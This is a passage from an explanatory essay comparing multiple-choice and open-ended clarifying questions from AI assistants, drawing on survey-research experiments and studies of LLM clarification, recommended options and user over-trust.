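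Two models did better with open-ended questions, one did better with multiple-choice questions, and one did equally well with both. All four asked fewer questions when they had to write multiple-choice ones, and GLM-5.1 asked about half as many. Some of the difference may therefore come from when the models stopped asking rather than from what they learned from the answers.

Ge and colleagues also tried menus without a write-in option, where the simulated user had to pick the closest answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell from 50.6% to 44.7%. The researchers warn against attributing the whole drop to removing the write-in option, because the model's later questions differed between the two versions.

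The test understates what free text can do. A model got credit for asking about a missing fact, whatever the answer contained. The simulated user also never volunteered anything, which removes one of the main advantages of an open question. If an assistant asked a real manager about the courier's route, the manager might add that the van has to be back by six because another driver needs it. With multiple-choice questions, the simulated user wrote in an answer every time the options didn't fit, which real people don't do.

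A change in method made more difference than the form of the question. Ge and colleagues' InterOPT procedure keeps a running list of gaps in the request and writes questions to fill them. With multiple-choice questions, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 50.6% to 67.5%, but it asked ten questions per problem. With open questions, it asked about five and reached 53.8%, while the best of the other open-question methods reached 58.3% with a similar number. In 41% of InterOPT's open-question runs, the model declared itself ready while important facts were still missing.

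## Whether the options change what people say they want

In the formulas for information gain and for the chance of doing the right task, a user's intention is fixed before the assistant asks. Steering is a change in what people say they want caused by how they are asked. If it occurs, an assistant can follow the user's choice exactly and still produce something the user would never have asked for.

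Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments to look for steering. They divide a sample at random, give each group a different version of a question and compare the answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that these experiments rarely show which version is better, because researchers have no outside record of people's preferences to check the answers against. A large difference between the groups shows only that the answers depend on which version people were given.

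### What people want from a job

In 1979, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a comparison of open and closed questions about work. Interviewers asked some people, "What would you most prefer in a job?" and let them answer freely. They handed others a card with five answers to choose from. The table shows the results as Kalton and Schuman report them.

| Answer on the card | Chose it from the card | Gave a matching answer to the open question |
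|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat fewer |
| None of these | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

The most common answers missing from the card were satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%), pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%) and working conditions (14.9%). Many people who would have said "satisfaction" probably chose "accomplishment" as the closest option. If so, the card mostly made their stated preference less precise rather than replacing it with a different one. Similarly, a user who wants one folder per trip might pick "Sort by date" from the photos menu because photos from the same trip have nearby dates.

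The figures for advancement are harder to explain this way. Nearly ten times as many people chose advancement from the card as mentioned promotion unprompted, and none of the common unlisted answers is similar in meaning.

Schuman and Presser suspected that they had written a poor list, so they ran two more experiments with a new one based on the open answers. The new list still covered only 58% of the answers people gave to the open question, and the open and closed forms still gave different results for the answers they had in common. This casts doubt on Lazarsfeld's plan to use open interviews to write closed questions. However, Schuman and Presser also kept some options for theoretical reasons, so a list designed only for coverage might have done better.

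The form of the question even affected which groups appeared to want different things. With the card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open question showed no such difference. In the later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern. A company that studied clicks on its menus could make a similar mistake by concluding that new users care more about duplicates than experienced users do, when the difference would disappear if everyone replied in their own words.

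Schuman and Presser had indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. In their later book, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), they write that the results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions". The same research produced one of the largest recorded differences between open and closed answers. When asked what matters most for preparing children for life, 61.5% of people chose "To think for themselves" from a list, while 4.6% gave that kind of answer without a list.

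### An invitation to answer something else

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (*Science*, 1987), Schuman and Scott tested how well a write-in option keeps the listed options from changing people's answers. They asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. For the closed version, they deliberately listed four problems that people rarely mentioned: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. They also told people at the end of the question that they could name a different problem if they preferred.

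The four problems made up about 2% of answers to the open question and 60% of answers to the closed one. Most people chose an option from a list designed to leave out what they would otherwise have said, even though the interviewer had just invited them to give their own answer.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans Want More Conservative Direction for GOP* (2008) reports a test with more sensible options, a telephone survey of 1,500 voters in the week after the 2008 American presidential election. The researchers split the voters into groups of 744 and 756 and asked which single issue mattered most in their choice of president. They read one group a list of five issues and gave the other group no list.

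| Issue | Open question | List of five |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 58% |
| The war in Iraq | 5% | 10% |
| Health care | 4% | 8% |
| Terrorism | 6% | 8% |
| Energy policy | Under 0.5% | 6% |
| Anything else | 43% | 8% |
| Don't know | 7% | 2% |

People chose every listed issue more often than they volunteered it in answer to the open question. The other answers to the open question included remarks about the candidates (9%), moral or social issues such as abortion (7%), and taxes or the distribution of income (7%). Some of these answers were probably close to a listed option too, since someone who cared about taxes could reasonably have chosen "the economy", but someone who voted on abortion had no close option.

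The economy came first in both versions, but the list hid much of the difference between John McCain's voters and Barack Obama's. Among McCain voters, 46% chose the economy from the list, but only 18% named it in answer to the open question. Among Obama voters, the figures were 68% and 50%. With the open question, more McCain voters named taxes or redistribution (8%) than Iraq (3%) or health care (2%).

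These three experiments also give a rough estimate of how often people reject a list that lacks their answer and give their own instead. If the two groups in each experiment had the same mix of answers in mind, the estimate is the share of unlisted answers in the multiple-choice version divided by the share of those answers in the open-ended version.

| Experiment | How the closed question treated other answers | Unlisted answers, open question | Unlisted answers, closed question | People with an unlisted answer who gave it |
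|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuman and Presser, work values | Asked for a choice from the card | Nearly 60% | About 1% | About 1 in 60 |
| Pew Research Center, election issues | Accepted them if volunteered | 43% | 8% | About 1 in 5 |
| Schuman and Scott, national problems | Invited them | Over 90% | About 40% | About 2 in 5 |

The estimated write-in rate is higher when the question more clearly invites unlisted answers, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that the invitation caused the increase. The estimates also count people who sincerely changed their minds after seeing the list as failing to write in their answer. In the photos example, where a fifth of users want something unlisted, the probability that a menu leads to the right task would be 0.80, 0.84 or 0.88 at the lowest, middle and highest write-in rates, compared with 0.82 for an open question. An assistant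 that offers a menu therefore has good reason to put the invitation in the question itself ("or tell me if it's something else") instead of relying on a small text field at the bottom of a card.

A write-in answer can also help other users. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes a survey in which New York's mayor's office asked residents how to make the city greener. Each person chose between two ideas at a time and could add their own, which the office showed to others after approving it. The office supplied 25 ideas, and 1,436 participants suggested another 464. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. Because participants supplied most of the ideas, they would have taken most of the top places even if their ideas were no better than the office's. However, the website that hosted this survey has hosted many others in which participants' ideas scored better than the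 organizers'. An assistant could likewise add "Put receipts in their own folder" to its photos menu once a few users had typed it.

### Why listed answers do so well

The simplest explanation is that a list reminds people of things. *Response Alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) cites another finding from Schuman and Presser, that people mentioned job security 13 percent less often when they had to think of it themselves. Reminding people is harmless in itself, but a list reminds them only of the options on it, which gives those options an advantage over equally good ones that the user has also forgotten.

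A list also shows people what kind of answer the question calls for. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) describes a 1986 study by Schuman and Scott about important social changes. Many people chose the invention of the computer when it was on a list, but few mentioned it when the question was open. They were probably thinking of wars and elections and did not realize that an invention would count.

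The options can widen as well as narrow what people consider. If a menu lists only dates, duplicates and file names, a user who wants the pictures straightened may think that the assistant just arranges files and that straightening is a separate job. If the menu also included "Fix crooked or dark pictures", the same user would learn that "tidy" can cover editing.

Schwarz and Hippler attribute much of this to the ordinary rules of conversation. People assume that whatever the other person says is relevant, so they treat the options as information about the question. If people learn from the options, even a complete list can affect their answers. Researchers had often thought of the options as a neutral way to record an opinion, which could distort it only by leaving something out.

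Examples in an open question have a similar effect. According to Schaeffer and Presser, people focus on the examples in a question when they search their memories, and someone who hears "health practitioners" may think only of doctors. OpenAI's model reply about the Valentine's card suggests a few tones, so it works partly like a menu, and a user who would have wanted something rude may not think of it.

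### Taking the first acceptable answer

People may also choose from a list to save effort. This is a form of satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer instead of the most accurate one. Researchers expect more satisficing when people are tired or uninterested, as they often are near the end of a long interview. An assistant's user may be tired or uninterested from the start, especially if the question interrupts something else.

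Some people will choose an option even if they have no view. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few people could have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion", the figure fell to 10% or less. The researchers thought that people guessed what the law was from its name and then gave a reasonable opinion of their guess, so the answers were not simply random. Users may do the same with an unfamiliar option such as Glean's "Platform-first" narrative.

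A "don't know" option also matters for familiar subjects. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, interviewers asked whether local courts were too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals. Only 6.8% of people said they didn't know, but 29.0% did when the question mentioned not having enough information as a possible answer. If an assistant offers three interpretations of a request and no "I'm not sure" option, some undecided users will pick one anyway, and the assistant will mistake their choices for instructions.

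People who do have a preference can use such an option to avoid thinking. Researchers have found the same problem with filter questions, which ask whether someone has an opinion before asking what it is. In one of Schwarz and Hippler's studies, everyone who said "no" to the filter then answered a general question about the same subject. The filter had apparently made them expect harder questions.

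An assistant that first asks "Do you have an arrangement in mind?" could discourage users in the same way. Someone may say "no" because they haven't planned a set of folders, even though they know they want to find last summer's pictures quickly. Users need less of a plan to say "yes" to "Is there anything you'd like to find more easily?"

### Order, wording and what looks normal

The experiments that Kalton and Schuman review found that the order of the options had only small effects, although it should matter if people take the first acceptable answer. People who read the options themselves slightly favoured the first. When interviewers read the options aloud, some studies found an advantage for the last one and others found almost none. In Kalton's experiments with four simple spoken questions, an option gained about two percentage points when it came first, which was barely significant.

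Listing an option therefore affects answers far more than putting it first. In the election survey, listing the economy raised its share by 23 percentage points. Researchers can also cancel out a small order effect by shuffling the options so that each one benefits equally often. This corrects a survey's average, but it doesn't help the individual user of an assistant, who sees only one order.

Order can have a much larger effect when a question narrows down a quantity step by step. Kalton and Schuman describe a study in which interviewers asked whether family income was more than a certain amount, then adjusted the amount. When they started at $5,000 and worked upwards, 37.5% of people reported an income of at least $15,000. When they started at $25,000 and worked downwards, 63.7% did. The answers differed by 26 points even though people could in principle look up their income. Many travellers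 have no exact budget, so the effect is likely to be at least as large if an assistant booking a trip asks "Would you spend more than $1,000?" and goes up from there.

People also treat the range of a scale as a sign of what is normal. Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 people how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the first scale, 16.2% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second.

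People don't usually keep count of the hours, so they had to estimate, and they assumed that the middle of the scale was typical. Suppose an assistant asks how many near-identical shots of a sunset to keep. If it offers one, two or three, the user will probably keep fewer than if it offers three, five or ten. Adding an "Other" field might not prevent this, because users can find an acceptable number on either list.

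The wording of an option can change its popularity even if its meaning hardly changes. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* describes a 2002 poll in which 52% of people wanted President Bush to focus on domestic policy and 34% on foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. The war on terrorism was only one part of foreign policy, but it was more vivid. Similarly, more users would probably choose "Rescue the best shot from each burst" than "Remove duplicates", even if the assistant deleted the same files.

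A yes/no question about one interpretation avoids the effects of a list but can make people more likely to agree. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame. In the first group, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame, while only 43.2% of the second group took that view by disagreeing with the statement they were given.

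Some users who say "yes" to "Shall I sort the photos by date?" might also have said "yes" if asked about sorting by place. The strength of this tendency to agree is uncertain, because Schuman and Presser found the evidence for it much less clear-cut than they had expected. But an assistant can easily reduce the risk by mentioning the alternative, as in "Shall I sort them by date or leave the order alone?"

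### What people leave out of open answers

An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but people tend to leave out what seems obvious, since in conversation they try to tell the other person something new. Schwarz and Hippler argue that people therefore under-report opinions they consider self-evident when asked open questions. For example, a user who asks for folders by year may care far more about keeping every original, but not mention it because they assume the originals won't be deleted.

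People may also leave something out because they aren't sure it is relevant. A closed question that lists it as an option removes that doubt. The user with the receipts might have thought of them when asked "What would you like the folder to look like?" but not mentioned them because receipts belong with tax papers rather than holiday pictures.

The wording of an open question also affects the answers. For decades, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and in recent years few have said global warming or the environment. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tried a new version of the question and found more concern about both. The old question listed no options, but it still directed attention to some problems and away from others.

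Schuman and Scott concluded from their experiments that neither open nor closed questions reliably rank what people consider important. An issue can rank high in the closed version because the researchers listed it, or low in the open version because nobody thought it was the sort of thing to mention. Schuman and Scott put more trust in comparisons, such as those between groups or years, as long as the question stays the same.

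Comparisons are a reasonable solution for a pollster, although the work-values experiments show that they can also depend on the form of the question. They don't help an assistant with one user, because knowing that this user is more interested in duplicates than the average person isn't enough to decide which files to delete.

Answers still have some value despite these results. Schuman warns against both "survey fundamentalism", which takes the percentages literally, and "survey cynicism", which assumes that researchers can get any answer they like. An experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that, on balance, open answers do reflect what matters to people. In Pew's election survey, the economy was the most common answer with or without the list.

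Survey practice also supports asking the open question first. Pew Research Center puts its open questions near the start of a survey because people who have already answered closed questions on a subject are much more likely to repeat ideas from them. If an assistant offers a menu that lists dates and duplicates but not receipts, and then asks "Anything else?", the answers will probably be more about dates and duplicates than about receipts.

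More recent experiments suggest that question format matters less when people have something definite to report. People usually appear to know more about politics in surveys when they can choose answers from a list. *Response options and the measurement of political knowledge* (2021), using a representative national sample, found that fundamental differences between open and closed questions affect conclusions about knowledge less than researchers had thought. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) gave people a report online and later corrected a false statement in it. People kept referring to the false statement about as often in open answers as in closed ones, including in a study with 323 participants.

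These experiments tested knowledge and inference, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences. They fit the view that a menu is unlikely to sway a user who has already decided on a folder for each year, as long as it includes that option. The risk is greater for someone who hasn't decided.

### Preferences that form during the question

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often work out what they prefer when someone asks, using whatever the question brings to mind. The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets, one with a high chance of winning a small amount and the other with a low chance of winning a large amount. Many people choose the first bet when asked which they would rather play, but set a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth.

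If these people had a fixed ranking of the two bets, both questions should have produced the same ranking. Asking for a price seems to make people focus on the amounts of money, while asking for a choice makes them give more weight to the chance of winning. Neither answer is a mistake, and a third question could not reveal which bet the person "really" preferred.

The same thing can happen when people judge their own lives. Schwarz and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose the midpoint or lower. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. People took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was numbered 0 and actual failure when it was numbered −5.

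A user who wants a tidy photos folder but hasn't decided how to organize it might pick "Sort by date" from a menu, yet give a different answer to an open question. This difference doesn't show that the menu led them away from a preference they already had, because the open question would also have shaped their answer by leaving them to rely on whatever came to mind.

This weakens a common argument for open questions, that they reveal the user's own wishes. Some ways of forming a preference are still better than others. Someone who has seen three sample layouts and thought about how they search for pictures has better grounds for a choice than someone who clicked the top option. One practical test is whether the user would choose the same thing if the options came in another order or had plainer labels. If so, the choice is more likely to still satisfy them a month later.

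Schuman and Presser called an attitude crystallized if it existed before the question was asked and stayed the same when it was asked again. They found that people are fairly good at saying how strongly they feel, and that weak attitudes are more likely to change. A user who says "I don't really mind, by date I suppose" shows the assistant that the preference is weak, which a click on "Sort by date" would hide. The assistant could then choose an arrangement that is easy to undo.

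### Recommended options and defaults

Coding assistants often say which option they favour. Anthropic has shipped its coding tool, Claude Code, with instructions for Claude to put any option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to the label. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has had a similar instruction for its question cards. The recommended option therefore has both the best position and an endorsement.

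Listing an option first probably has little effect by itself, judging by the survey experiments. Recommending it could have much more, because a recommendation gives users a reason to stop reading. The recommendation may also be what they need. A coding assistant that has read the whole project may find that only one database library fits the existing code, and a programmer who follows its recommendation is using that information.

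A recommendation is harder to justify when the choice depends on the user's taste or purpose. An assistant that has opened the photos folder knows how many files are exact copies, but not whether the user thinks of their pictures by year or by trip. If it recommends "Sort by year", its only support is a guess about people in general. Giving the reason beside the label, such as "Recommended: 212 files are exact copies" or "Recommended: most people like this", would help users tell whether a recommendation is based on what is in their folder.

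Evidence on defaults, meaning what happens if someone doesn't choose, gives some idea of how strong this influence can be. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% chose to be donors.

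A default doesn't always lead people away from what they would have chosen. Here the opt-out default gave almost the same result as the neutral version, which asked people directly, and only the opt-in default changed the outcome. Researchers usually explain the effect of defaults by saying that keeping the default takes no effort, that people read it as advice, and that giving it up can feel like a loss.

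The user still has to click a recommended option on a menu, so it is not a true default. Like a default, it suggests a choice, but it saves little effort compared with clicking another option. The closest thing to a default in current products is Glean's Skip button, which leaves the assistant to choose reasonable settings itself. A user who skips the questions accepts those settings without seeing them, so the effect could be stronger than that of a "recommended" label. It would also be harder to detect, since a skipped question leaves no record of what the user would have picked.

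### Suggestions from language models

Survey researchers usually show everyone the same prewritten options, while a language model writes new ones for each user and can base them on what that user has just said. Tailoring the options could reduce steering by making the list more relevant, or increase it by making each option sound more convincing.

Experiments on AI writing aids show that suggestions can affect opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People who received the suggestions were more likely to argue for that side in the post, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it.

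The assistant had stopped making suggestions by the time of the survey, and people still reported views closer to the one it had promoted, so the result can't be due only to people accepting convenient sentences. However, the researchers deliberately biased the model on a contested subject. An assistant that lists three ways to sort photos isn't promoting a position, so any effect on what the user wants would come from which options it happened to list.

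A model's suggestions can push different people towards the same answer even when nobody intends it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', although nobody had told the model to favour American habits.

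If an assistant offers everyone the same three ways to organize folders, by date, duplicates or file name, more people may end up with folders organized in those ways, and the company's records will seem to show that this is what people want. A model trained on those records would then be even more likely to offer the same three options. Asking a random sample of users an open-ended question would show whether the options still match what people say unprompted.

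Neither writing experiment compared a menu with an open question. In both, suggestions appeared while people were writing their own answers, so the results apply as much to open questions as to menus. For example, an assistant might ask "What would you like the folder to look like?" in a text field that offers to complete the user's sentence. GATE's check for shifted preferences did use questions written by a model, but it combined the different forms of question and could have detected only a large shift in one direction.

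A direct test would need real users with real folders. Researchers could randomly assign each person to a menu or an open question, carry out the request, and then show them the result that the most common answer to the other form would have produced. A week later, they could ask which arrangement each person would keep, which would also cover people who had no preference at the start. They would need to shuffle the options and vary the "recommended" label separately to tell whether people had responded to the list itself, its order or the recommendation.

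## What each form does to effort, answers and later checking

In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire to prepare clients for their first meeting with a designer and used it to compare typed answers with selected ones.

They made four versions. Two asked people to type their answers, and the other two also let people choose from lists of answers, pairs of opposite adjectives, pictures or colours. In one version of each kind, an AI model, GPT-4o mini, asked the questions in a chat. In the AI version with choices, the model wrote options to suit the person's earlier answers. People who disliked the options could type an answer instead, so the study compares open questions with menus that have a write-in option.

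Fifty people took part, with 11 to 15 using each version. They imagined they were about to discuss the visual identity of their workplace, a club or a made-up project, then worked through up to 17 questions on subjects such as their needs, budget and deadline.

### Clearer answers from a less dependable tool

People rated the versions with choices about half a point lower for dependability, which covers how predictable a tool is and how much control people feel they have over it. Adding AI lowered the rating by about another half point. Choosing from lists didn't make the tool feel significantly more efficient, although saving effort is the main argument for them. People felt equally prepared for the meeting whichever version they had used.

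Their comments suggest why the choices made people trust the tool somewhat less. One person found the tool "too closed and mechanical" at times, particularly when the listed answers didn't closely match what they meant. The same person liked the button for typing an answer but wanted the text field open from the start. Another person thought complex questions had too few options. However, one person who had to type everything was unsure how much freedom they had and doubted whether they had answered correctly.

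A researcher who didn't know which version each answer came from scored the answers for clarity, from 0 to 2. When AI was present, answers from the version with choices scored 0.36 points higher than typed answers. This difference may not mean that the choices gave designers more information, because the top score was for complete sentences without significant grammatical mistakes. A person who clicks on a sentence written by a model gets full marks for the model's grammar. A typed answer such as "blue, friendly, nothing like a bank" may score lower even if it tells the designer more.

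The other results also suggest that the gain came from the model's wording. Without AI, the average scores for choices and typed answers differed by only about 0.06 points. Answers in the versions with choices were also 63 characters longer on average, which would make sense if the options were full phrases. Paludan and colleagues report no similar gain in the answers' relevance or specificity, which probably matter more to a designer.

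Designers from seven companies then gave their opinions of the tool. One said that a single adjective for a brand often needs an explanation, because otherwise the designer has to guess what the client meant. Some worried that clients would accept the model's suggestions uncritically and end up with a shallow idea of their needs. Others wanted the tool to suggest no solutions and ask only questions that make clients reflect.

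The researchers recommend always offering free text and letting people go back and change their answers, which the chat versions didn't allow. None of the participants was really looking for a new visual identity, so the study can't show which answers would have led to a better design.

### Menus for database questions

Menus did better in a test with a different kind of task. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, studied people who ask a database questions in ordinary language and rely on a model to write the query. One request in their collection is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." It is ambiguous in four places:

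- Revenue could be before or after discounts.
- It could include or exclude returned goods.
- The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's.
- Any of four dates connected with an order could be the one that has to fall in 1995.

These possibilities combine into 32 readings, far too many for one menu. Hu and colleagues instead show a separate short menu for each ambiguous point, so the user looks through ten options. Once the user has chosen, the system displays the query and its results. The user can then switch to another option to see how the figures change. Vague words such as "high" get a slider, because no list could contain every possible threshold. Users can also reject a question they think is unnecessary.

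Eight people who regularly analyse data tried this system and one that asked its questions in a conversation. Each person made three requests to each system, and half started with one system and half with the other. The table shows their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Rating | Conversation | Menus and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| Frustration | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Mental demand | 3.50 | 2.75 |
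| Time pressure | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Confidence in the result | 5.25 | 5.38 |
| How clearly the system showed its interpretation | 5.13 | 5.75 |

Participants rated the menus better on every measure, but the researchers ran no significance tests. The difference in effort ratings totals only seven points across eight people, so a couple of enthusiastic participants could account for much of it. It is consistent with the GATE study, though, where people found yes/no questions among the least demanding ways to state their preferences.

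The eight participants particularly liked the panel of interpretations and the preview of the results, so it is hard to say how much the listed answers helped by themselves. The menus also showed all the ambiguous points together, while the conversational system was built to ask about one at a time. An assistant could show a preview after a typed answer too, and might get some of the same benefit.

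Hu and colleagues also used a simulated user to compare the methods. OpenAI's o4-mini got the intended result about equally often with menus (42%) and conversation (44%), but the estimated effort was 18 with menus and 34 with conversation. The estimate counts writing a piece of text as ten times the work of reading one. Reading is usually easier, but a measure with that ratio will almost always favour menus.

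Real menus may also take more reading than these, because models list ambiguities that aren't there, which users then have to read and dismiss. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting found every ambiguous point and every interpretation in 61% of the tasks, the best result in the test. But it never produced exactly the right list, because whenever it found everything, it also added something the human experts had rejected. The newer GPT-6 Sol found everything in 41% of the tasks and gave exactly the right list in 9%.

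### Questions that help people think

An analyst who wants last year's revenue probably has little to gain from a long discussion of what revenue means, but someone writing to a friend after a twenty-year quarrel may find the questions useful in themselves.

In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), people asked a model for a short document, such as an email, a memo or a letter divorcing their cat. The model then asked three questions, which they answered by typing. It wrote one document using the answers and another using only the request, and people compared the two without being told which was which.

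In one comparison, 65 people judged 71 pairs of documents. They preferred the document that used their answers in 41 pairs, the other document in 25, and neither in 5. Some of that lead may have come from the instructions, because the model was told to add "creative original insights" only when it had the answers. People asked for revisions in 36 cases, and after those revisions the difference was no longer significant. Questions may therefore save a round or two of corrections without leading to a better final document.

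In a pilot, the model asked some fill-in-the-blank questions, asking for details such as the user's name or organisation. Users saw little value in these because they could easily add such details later. Tix rewrote the instructions to encourage more insightful questions. In the main study, 74% of users agreed that answering had made them think about their request in new ways. One said the questions would be valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself".

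Only a minority found it annoying to answer questions after explaining what they wanted. But 14 of the original 89 requests came from people who left before finishing, and some of them may have left because of the questions.

Tix concludes that users value open-ended, thought-provoking questions more than simple requests for information. Its evidence is people's comments and the change since the pilot, not a randomised comparison of the two kinds of question. Nobody was shown a multiple-choice question either, and one such as "Do you want to apologise, explain your side or just say hello?" would also give the estranged friend something to think about. The study does suggest that an assistant can waste an open question by asking for something trivial.

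### What search engines found out about poor questions

Before chat assistants became popular, Microsoft's search engine Bing already asked some users to clarify their searches by showing a question above the results with two to five answers to click. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) examined more than 74 million times Bing showed these questions.

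The wording of a question affected clicks much more than the number of answers it offered. Bing most often used general questions that fit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about…?", but relatively few people clicked on an answer. Questions suited to particular searches, such as "Who are you shopping for?" and "What are you trying to do?", got many more clicks. The most successful wording got several times as many clicks as the least successful. By contrast, questions with two answers got 5% fewer clicks than average, and questions with three got 5% more. Adding a fourth or fifth answer made hardly any difference.

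"What are you trying to do?" resembles the neutral questions reference librarians ask, and here it worked with answers attached. Multiple-choice questions can therefore be used to clarify a user's purpose as well as the meaning of a word. Since every question came with listed answers, the data can't show whether people would have typed a reply.

Zamani and colleagues also found that clicks depended partly on the position and size of the answers. When Bing showed the same two answers in both orders, an answer usually got slightly more clicks on the left. Answers that took up more space on the screen also got more clicks. An assistant that gives a longer description to the option it ranks highest could therefore unintentionally lead more users to choose it.

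Sessions in which people used the clarifying questions showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall, based on signs such as quickly leaving a result or rewording a search. But Bing asked questions only for some searches, and only some users answered them, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers say the comparison isn't fully representative.

Trained annotators were less impressed by the menus, rating only 6% of a sample as good and 87% as fair, mostly because they could think of a meaning that the answers left out. Searchers could get round a missing meaning by ignoring the question and using the ordinary results beneath it. A user whose assistant stops work until they answer can do so only if there is a write-in option or a skip button.

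In a smaller experiment, reported in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of bad questions. They gave 89 people web searches to complete, some with clarifying questions and some without. For a search about Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

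People rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5 when they saw no questions, 3.65 when they saw only good ones and 3.00 when they saw only poor ones. With good questions, they took longer but found more correct results, averaging 3.0 in 90 seconds compared with 1.9 in 67 seconds without questions. The groups were fairly small and results varied a lot from person to person, so the order of these averages is more believable than the exact gaps between them.

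People who saw only poor questions still clicked on an answer 28% of the time, so a click is weak evidence that a menu made sense to the user. Zou and colleagues also found that following a poor question with a good one improved satisfaction only slightly, to an average of 3.04, which was still lower than when people saw no questions.

A related study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that even questions of middling quality did harm, and concluded that it may be better not to ask them. The experiment with 89 people had more mixed results for middling questions. People who saw only those were almost as satisfied as people who saw only good ones (3.63), but they found an average of 1.6 correct results, slightly fewer than people who saw no questions. Both studies found that the worst questions did harm.

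These questions were all multiple-choice, so a poor open question might annoy users more or less than they did. An open question takes longer to answer, but one like "What would you like to know about Bellevue?" doesn't steer the user toward Bellevue Hospital.

### Why the results depend on the task

The people who liked multiple-choice questions and the people who liked open-ended ones were doing different tasks. In the database study, the possible answers were already in the database, so the model could check, for example, whether a column recorded the date of an order. Where people liked open-ended questions, the model needed information it could not have found in a file, such as why two friends had stopped speaking.

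The users also differed in how well they knew what they wanted. An analyst can often recognise the right definition of revenue as soon as they see it, while the letter writer may not know whether they want to apologise until they try to explain what happened. For the letter writer, typing an answer is part of writing the letter, and a menu would spare them some effort they might have been glad to make.

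Seeing the result right away also helped. If the analyst picks the wrong date, the figures change on the screen and they can pick again. Paludan and colleagues' mock clients couldn't do this, because a designer would turn their answers into a logo weeks later. It is reasonable to feel less in control when choosing between "playful" and "serious" without knowing what either will look like.

### People check less after answering questions

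All of these studies looked at what happens up to when the user gets a result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do next, and found that those who had answered clarifying questions checked the result less carefully.

The experiment had 180 participants, most of whom used AI tools daily or weekly. Each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, each with one firm requirement and one preference that the instructions left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

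Half of the participants received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each with two options that described an advantage and a drawback. The questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed the person's answers.

The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance. Everyone saw one that met all the requirements and two that each deliberately broke one. In the lock example, a person who chose to install it themselves might be shown a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with them.

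| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. People who had answered questions also spent less time deciding whether to ask for changes. They opened the sources behind a recommendation somewhat less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

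People who were asked the questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better, were more satisfied with it and made fewer requests based on personal taste (11% of recommendations, compared with 19%). The assistant had evidently learned their preferences from the questions. But they also felt less need to double-check, although the error rate was the same in both groups.

### Errors in the matters the assistant had asked about

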